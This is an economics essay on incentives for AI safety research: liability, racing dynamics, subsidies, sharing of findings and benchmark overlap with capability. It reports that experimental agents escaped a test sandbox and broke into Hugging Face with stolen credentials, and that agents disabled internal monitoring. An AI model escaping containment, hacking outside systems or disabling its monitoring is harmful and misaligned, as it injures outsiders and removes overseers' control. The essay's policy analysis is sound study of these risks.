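These results apply to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which training makes rarer in a fairly predictable way. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The comparison also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and can set fines as high as necessary. Those assumptions are much more plausible for a travel chatbot's mistakes than for an attack on a power grid.

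### Liability and the Hugging Face break-in

Liability gives an AI company a reason to prevent accidents, just as having to compensate its neighbours for noise gives a bakery a reason to be quieter. Tsoy extends the model to make the provider legally liable for accidents. If the law only moved existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety spending and profits would stay the same, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. New liability would increase safety spending as long as training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it could reduce safety spending, because it would make the business less profitable.

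Liability therefore adds most to the incentive for safety when the victims are outsiders, since neither the AI company nor its customers would otherwise bear the loss. OpenAI caused such an accident in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, the Associated Press reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). About 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

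California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. He argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments, which is close to the economist's argument for liability.

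Bonta also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out, or removes them, when it trains and tests models internally. If true, this is what we would expect from a company that responds mainly to its customers, who use only the released models. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

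The fines in the case may be small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, and OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, or 4% of the cost of the study in the running example. The total could be much larger if the court counted differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those demands could cost OpenAI far more than the fines and are probably the stronger incentive.

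OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards before California sued. It said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. The prospect of a lawsuit may have contributed to these changes. A coalition of 15 states wanted the company to account for the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In a letter, the attorneys general warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026).

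An earlier case followed a similar sequence. In 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken since, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). We can't separate the fear of a court judgment from the fear of bad publicity in either case, but the distinction hardly matters for the view that companies have their own reasons to pay for safety.

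In the running example, suppose the study would prevent $40 million of harm to outsiders for which courts would otherwise make the five companies pay in equal shares. Each company would then avoid an expected $8 million in damages on top of its original $3 million benefit. The study would be worth $11 million to each, so any one of them would gain by buying it alone. Liability would thus give the companies a financial stake in part of the outsiders' $85 million benefit. But it wouldn't end free riding, because a company would gain $1 million if it paid for the study and $11 million if somebody else did.

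Liability also gives companies a reason to take any kind of precaution, and research may not be the cheapest kind. After a model escapes from a test environment, the obvious response is to build a better barrier around the environment. That protects the public from one company's tests, but others may learn little from it.

Lawsuits can even discourage research. Bonta supported his case with OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring, and a research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects its findings to be used against it in court has a reason not to look for such problems, or not to publish what it finds. But concealment also carries legal risks. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and alleges that it had publicly disclosed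 only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

### Where these motives run out

Liability gives a company less reason to pay for safety when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. If a company is worth $500 billion and its next model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on research that would remove the danger, which is 5% of what the research would be worth to society. Tsoy's assumption that fines can always be large enough therefore doesn't hold in this case. Insurance pools could make more money available for victims, though hardly on this scale.

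Customers can't make up for this, because they mostly don't see the harms a company prevents. OpenAI said that the July break-in hadn't affected its customers' data or the working of its products, so an ordinary ChatGPT user had no reason to notice anything wrong. A business choosing between two AI models can compare their answers, but it can't easily find out how well each company contains its experiments or how many near misses it has had. Even a well-informed customer who paid more to a careful company would get only a tiny share of the benefit, because the protection would extend to everyone else on the internet.

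Companies have the strongest commercial motive to fund research on faults that paying customers notice. I expect them to fund most of this work without help, though perhaps somewhat less than their customers as a group would want. Liability extends the motive to accidents that hurt identifiable outsiders and that a court can trace to one company. Companies now have this kind of motive to fund research on containing and monitoring AI agents.

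Neither customer demand nor the threat of lawsuits gives companies much reason to fund research on dangers that are still hypothetical, or so large that they would bankrupt the company responsible. Work on model organisms, for example, has no buyers, and no victim can sue over a fault that has appeared only in an experiment. Companies also have little reason to fund tests that mainly help regulators or the owners of computer networks, unless those groups can pay for them.

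The kinds of safety research that companies have reason to fund can change, and this may have happened with research on the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Delaney and Guest found few papers on this from the three companies they studied up to mid-2024. Since then, hundreds of agents acting together have broken into a real company, and AI companies now have a clear financial reason to study how that happened. But they gained that reason only after the accident, which would be too late if the first accident did irreversible harm.

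## The case that competition for speed matters more than research funding

Suppose a donor pays for the $10 million study, and the researchers publish a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims. An AI company runs the test on its newest model, and the model fails. Fixing the fault would take three months, but a rival plans to release its model next month. If the company releases its model without fixing it, the study has protected nobody. Safe deployment is also a weakest-effort good, so one company that does this can endanger everyone, even if the others wait.

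Some economists therefore think speed is a bigger problem than research funding. Even the heads of AI companies describe themselves as caught in a race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two companies whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other doesn't.

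### Safety knowledge and time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) directly compares safety spending with limits on speed. It models three identical companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company devotes 50% of its computing power, or compute, to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

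Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The danger in any month that people lose control of AI is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the AI's capability. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model that capable in use, which accumulates for as long as the company stays at that level. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model, and its total depends on how far the company advances, however long that takes. Knowledge reduces both dangers. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

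If s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, S grows each month by:

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

At the 5% share, the bracket equals 1, so a year of research adds 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, to S and cuts all later hazard to e^(−1.03), or about 36%, of what it would have been. Quadrupling the share to 20% raises the bracket only to 1.5, because returns diminish and because Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute. (Companies learn something from studying the models they have released.) A year at the higher share cuts later hazard to about 21%, but two years at 5% would cut it to about 13%. In this model, extra time is a very effective substitute for money, although the company is exposed to some danger during the extra year.

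Gan then calculates the probability of catastrophe when every company must spend a given share on safety, with and without a common limit on speed:

| | 5% of compute on safety | 25% of compute on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Common limit on speed | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety removes about 21 percentage points of risk if the companies keep racing, while a speed limit alone removes about 69. This is partly because companies respond to the safety requirement by racing harder. They raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, which leaves none for customers. Gan probably exaggerates this response by leaving out the revenue companies would lose if they turned customers away.

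The speed limit in the table is also extreme. It cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute and stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Few governments could hold back every competitor, including foreign ones, for an extra four years. If the limit can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the risk is 47% with safety spending still at 5%. A one-year delay reduces the risk only slightly more than the higher safety spending does, so the case for putting speed first depends heavily on how long a slowdown could last.

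### Taking the compute from customers

A company could also do more safety research by serving its customers less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to examine what a regulator could achieve this way with one company. The regulator may cut customers' services during the takeoff period by 11.5%, or roughly two months' worth. It moves compute from customers to safety research, leaving the pace of capability research unchanged. It moves more at the start, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger.

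This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without any delay. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well improves the result by less than one point at this budget. So in Gan's framework, safety spending can reduce the risk considerably by itself, provided that the company doesn't respond to greater safety by going faster. It can't do that here because the regulator sets the pace.

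Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how much compute customers could use after the takeoff period. Slowing capability research means customers wait longer for better models and for the computers that capability research will no longer need. If customers could use more than about 63.5% of all compute after takeoff, the wait would harm them more than giving up compute now. Otherwise, the compute should come from capability research. Gan adds that, according to one AI company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that split, capability research should give up the compute even if customers could later use everything it released.

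### The contest and the hazard externality

To see why companies race in this model, consider one that could slow down and arrive a month later. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the total hazard, H. The company will accept the extra month only if H falls by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

If the three companies set a common limit to maximise their joint profits, they would accept it for a fall of only r, or 0.25%. N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a profit is worth if it comes a month later. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value.

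Of the 8.25 points, 0.25 come from impatience and 0.5 from the hazard externality, which is the catastrophe risk that one company's speed imposes on others. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three, but the company that speeds up considers only its own loss, a third of the total. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the market. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. The industry as a whole gains nothing when one company improves its chances at its rivals' expense, just as it gains nothing when one firm's research takes customers from another.

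How much of the excess risk the race explains depends on the order of the calculation. If winning the market no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the result under the common limit. If companies first had to count all the hazard they created for one another, the risk would fall to 33%, and the race would then explain only 39% of the gap. Gan averages the two figures to get 65%. Liability works mainly on the hazard externality, so it would leave much of the race in place. However, Gan counts only the losses of AI companies, and including the public's losses would make the externality much larger.

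A careful company can't do much about the race by itself. If one of the three companies slowed to the common limit, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk would still be 57%. On September 29, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race.

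### How much depends on assumed numbers

These probabilities are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project that expresses high uncertainty and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". In the same example, regulation reduces the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates from it how quickly safety research must reduce danger, which gives the 0.086 in the formula above. The model therefore assumes that a year's pause would help a great deal, so it isn't surprising that slowing down looks valuable.

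Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. No contest strength produces it if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%.

The direction of the main comparison is fairly robust. A common speed limit still reduces the risk to 3.8% if the risk at full speed is 25%, and it reduces a 75% risk to 4% if the takeoff period lasts 36 months. The contest's role is less robust, because its average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25%, making the hazard externality the larger cause.

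More basically, models like these can show that a race is dangerous, but not whether another $10 million from a donor would do more good in safety research or in work on slowing the race. That depends on how much safety, and how much delay, the money would buy. Gan's racing companies don't choose how much to spend on safety, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between great powers, also takes the rate of safety learning as given.

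### The number of competitors

With more companies in the race, each has more rivals to beat and bears a smaller part of the shared loss. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Part of this increase comes from the industry's growth, since each new company adds its own compute.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) removes that complication by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the companies. They compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, and each splits its resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

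When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of ending in a disaster that costs every company $200 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $100 billion. On average, the winner loses $80 billion. But if a rival wins, a company loses $120 billion on average, because the disaster costs it just as much. If it can't stop the others, it is better off trying to win. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them.

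Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few companies, extra resources can reduce the risk because each company can spend more on both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Concentration would also reduce free riding on safety research, as in the earlier example of five companies and $15 million. Both are arguments for an industry with few companies, but neither covers what else a few very powerful companies might do with their position.

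The models differ on whether competitors would follow a company that slowed down. According to UChicago Harris, they should slow down too if the company's commitment to go slowly is credible. In Gan's model, they may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize, and any slowdown is only partial.

### When subsidies make AI less safe

If companies compete mainly on speed, money intended to help them be safer can end up paying for more speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a company more likely to win but may also make its system harder to keep safe:

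safety = constant × (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company multiplies the compute it uses for safety and for performance by the same factor c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Increasing both together therefore makes the company less safe if θ is greater than α/β.

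Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. A company that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. If those odds were 9 to 1, they fall to about 7.6 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to nearly 12%. If θ were 0.5, the same doubling would reduce the chance of disaster to about 8.5%. So a subsidy that makes compute cheaper for everyone can increase or reduce the danger, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for the most advanced systems.

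Subsidising only one company can reduce safety if the subsidy is small, but a very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the company cares about performance only as a way to win. If it also profits directly from better performance, it may keep pursuing it.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful company typically works better than subsidising its rivals if that company is much more careful than they are, meaning it believes safety is much more expensive to achieve. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often reduces safety overall. Rivals may cut corners to keep up, and the careful company's extra spending may not make up for it. The researchers got these results by solving their model on a computer for many combinations of input values, and did not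 prove them mathematically.

The subsidies in this model pay for compute that a company can use as it likes. A grant for safety research alone should be less likely to backfire, but the company might respond by moving its own compute from safety to performance. Funders can largely avoid this by paying people outside the companies to do research the companies would not have done themselves.

### Whether safety research encourages haste

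Even research done outside the companies might speed up the race. The online essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and politicians can easily see from those that are obscure or hard to understand. Leaders are unlikely to release a model with an obvious fault, but they may well release one with a fault they don't recognise. Suppose a model insults its users and also hides its aims, and the company would need a year to fix the insults. If outside researchers show the company how to fix them in three months, it releases the model nine months earlier, with the more dangerous fault still there. On this argument, work on obvious problems may be worthless or even harmful, and making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

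A similar argument is that safety work that prevents serious but limited accidents also removes a warning. Such accidents alert companies, governments and the public to the danger, as the Hugging Face break-in did in July 2026. Without them, companies may continue at full speed until their systems are capable enough to cause an accident that nobody can contain. People who accept this argument would rather fund research that doesn't prevent these warnings, such as long-shot attempts to solve alignment or ways to check that countries are complying with a treaty.

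Both arguments assume that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved, or at least react strongly to visible accidents. Several people who replied to the essay doubted this. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". In 2026, reactions to the dangers of AI were stronger but still mixed. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other AI companies supported him. Yet the accord the companies signed that month contained no speed limit.

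The argument about haste is also hard to reconcile with the view that competition is the main problem. If fear of rivals makes companies release models whatever their faults, fixing those faults doesn't bring the release forward. There can still be a weaker effect, because safer technology gives companies less reason to be cautious, and Gan's model includes it. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies respond by putting 61% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain, a substantial loss that still leaves most of the benefit.

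Working on visible problems can also help solve hidden ones. According to the essay, this reply comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gives the example that aligning today's models may teach people how to align much more capable ones. Letting accidents happen as a warning is risky, because nobody can ensure that the first serious one will be small.

### Why a speed limit needs safety research

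In Gan's model, slowing down means that companies spend more months with each dangerous model in use, but it also gives them time to learn about safety, which is its only benefit. At the baseline rate, each extra month reduces all later hazard by about 8%. Without that learning, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure, and Gan finds that neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would choose to slow down. Some of the learning would happen without dedicated research, but at the baseline share that research doubles the pace.

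Supporters of a speed limit generally want to use the extra time for safety research. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

Faster safety progress can also make it easier for companies to slow down voluntarily. In a second model of two competing companies, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety advances at a steady rate and danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of it. Companies that stay level with safety can still advance as fast as it does, so they give up less by holding back when safety advances faster. Both companies race when the danger from getting ahead is low. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or mutual restraint can happen, and at high levels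 restraint can last but constant racing can't. Faster safety progress makes restraint possible in more cases, but the companies may still race if the danger is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as they possibly could.

Restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide what they have built, because one can gain a longer lead before the others find out and respond. Better ways for outsiders to measure the abilities of unreleased models could therefore help slow the race. Companies have little reason to pay for this research, as with other tests that mainly help outsiders, so it probably needs outside funding even if competition for speed is the larger problem.

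## Whether safety findings stay with the company that pays for them

A company that pays for a safety study can publish the result, share it with chosen partners or keep it secret. People who think markets fund too little safety research mostly assume that findings spread whatever the company does. Those who think companies have their own reasons to pay can reply that a company may keep a finding to itself and use it to win customers.

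Secrecy can get a study funded but waste most of its value. Suppose, in the running example, that one of the five AI companies could keep the study's result to itself and so win $8 million of business from its rivals. The study would be worth $11 million to that company, which would pay the $10 million cost. But only that company's models would become safer. If each company's models account for a fifth of the $85 million benefit to outsiders, outsiders would gain $17 million, and the study would be worth $20 million to the world instead of $100 million. That total excludes the $8 million, because the rivals lose what the company wins.

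### What AI companies publish and what they hold back

AI companies publish a lot of safety research. Of the 80 company papers that Delaney and Guest sorted, 31 were about better ways to use human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what the numbers inside a model represent). Ten were about robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs), and nine were about safety evaluations. In a broader count covering January 2020 to March 2025, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 20% of the companies' papers on generative AI (255 of 1,272), compared with 14% for universities.

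These counts exclude work the companies didn't publish. Delaney and Guest write that companies may keep safety work private because it could help competitors build more capable systems, help foreign governments, or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper, so an unpublished finding isn't necessarily a secret.

Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall may not be real, because Finke's count missed a separate site where, as a reader pointed out, Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another commenter objected that safety's share of publications is a poor measure of its share of research, because companies rarely publish the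 work that makes their best language models more capable. If companies can keep most of their capability research private, they could presumably keep much of their safety research private too, which would make it excludable, but so far they have often chosen to publish it.

DeepMind appears to have become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its lead (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google's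 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Finke adds that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get permission to publish.

All of this comes from interviews about one company, which is weak evidence for an industry-wide trend. Other companies have released tools as well as papers. For example, Anthropic's Petri, a program that uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour, is free for anyone to run. OpenAI published damaging findings about its own agents in 2026, although California alleges that it did not disclose most of the incidents.

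### The Frontier Model Forum and direct exchanges

Companies can also share a finding with each other without publishing it. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in July 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. A typical flaw is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

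Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The information they share is a club good, though the Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

The agreement mainly covers warnings. It doesn't oblige members to hand over new training methods, and because sharing is voluntary, a member can read the others' reports and contribute little. Outsiders can't check whether this happens because, as Felstead notes, very few details of the arrangement are public. Members also use the Forum commercially. According to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share information through it about rivals that use the three companies' model outputs to train cheaper models.

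Some exchanges take place outside the Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation, but only of models they had already released. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the self-regulatory body for American brokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

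### What competition law allows

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the joint evaluation may have left out unreleased models because the companies feared American competition law. The paper explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

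Courts would normally judge the sharing of a safety finding under antitrust law's rule of reason, and two statutes reduce the legal risk further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under that rule, and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats altogether. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction of output, which the first statute expressly excludes from its protection.

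Companies could also once rely on official guidelines. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a collaboration judged under the rule of reason was presumed legal if its participants together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI companies together would probably exceed that share, so the presumption might not have helped them much. The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, and asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, while the American Antitrust Institute opposed any safe harbours.

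The public argument in autumn 2026 was mostly about slowing AI development. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already illegally agreed to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

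Antitrust law seems to be a modest obstacle to sharing research findings. The competition lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead worries that cautious companies may hold back even where they would win in court. This is most plausible when sharing a finding would also reveal an unreleased model or a company's plans.

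### Why a published method can be hard to copy

A company can publish a method and still be almost the only one able to use it. Papers rarely record every failed attempt and every setting that mattered, so a rival may need someone who has done the work before. OpenAI published its method for training on human feedback, but anyone who wanted to copy it still had to collect their own human rankings and pay for the computing. Some methods also require access to a model's internals. For example, outside researchers can't run a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity if they can reach the model only through a chat window. A company that can run the detector may have to refit it for each new model.

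Know-how moves when people change jobs. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in one year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki that Fortune reports. So the difficulty of copying know-how probably protects a company less against its main rivals than against universities and small firms, which can't easily hire these people.

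A safety finding can be hard to copy without being profitable for the company that paid for it. Suppose that company publishes the $10 million study, and each of the other four must spend $2 million to adapt the method to its own models. Each still gains $1 million by adopting it, and the funder is no better off than before. If adapting the method costs $4 million, the other four won't adopt it, because it is worth only $3 million to each of them. Outsiders then lose four-fifths of their $85 million benefit, or $68 million, because the four companies won't spend a total of $16 million. A donor who paid for clear instructions and working code might do more good here than one who paid for another study.

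### Four kinds of finding

Which kind of good a finding is depends on what it consists of as well as on whether the company publishes it.

| Finding | Kind of good | What keeps others out | What gets out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general theory, such as why training can give a model hidden aims | Public, once published | Very little | Nearly all of it, since it fits in a paper |
| A training method | Club while secret; public once published, though few can use it | Secrecy, computing costs and know-how | Whatever departing staff remember |
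| An evaluation | Public if anyone may see the questions; club if only chosen testers may | Withholding the questions | The results, if the testers report them |
| A company's internal monitoring system | Private in operation; its design is a club good | Its ties to the company's own computers and staff | General lessons about what to watch for |

A secret training method is still non-rival, so it counts as a club good, in effect one with a single member. A monitoring system in operation is rival, because the staff who review its alerts and the computers that run it can't serve another company at the same time.

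Once an evaluation's questions are public, companies may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores less informative. Keeping some questions secret keeps the test useful for longer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it.

The general theory is the clearest public good of the four, and a company gains the least by paying for it. A company will pay for its own monitoring system anyway.

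### The "Safetywashing" study

So far this section has treated safety findings as distinct from findings that make models more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety really measure something distinct. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put all the tests on the same scale.
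2. They combined the 12 scores into a single capability score, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

The capability score is a weighted sum:

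capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's score on the first test, measured from the average of all the models, and w₁ is that test's weight. Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

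| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
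| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks tracked general ability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its "safety" scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and suggest that researchers are tempted to do something similar when they apply for grants. How closely safety scores track ability also depends on the measure used. One measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

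The study usefully recommends that funders prefer problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. If a weakness goes away as models grow, companies will remove it through their ordinary business. But the study compares models, not research projects. It shows that more capable models tend to score well on certain safety tests, which doesn't establish that research on those topics makes models more capable. A low correlation between capability and scores on a safety test also doesn't prove that the test is good.

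### Later tests of the overlap

Later work supports the main finding and complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on ability tests than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception. The accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known bias test, resembled a reasoning test more than it resembled other bias tests, although it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

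Even safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked the models differently, so "safety" may be too broad for a single score to measure. Format also mattered, since tests in which another AI model graded free-form answers tended to rank the models similarly, whatever their stated subject.

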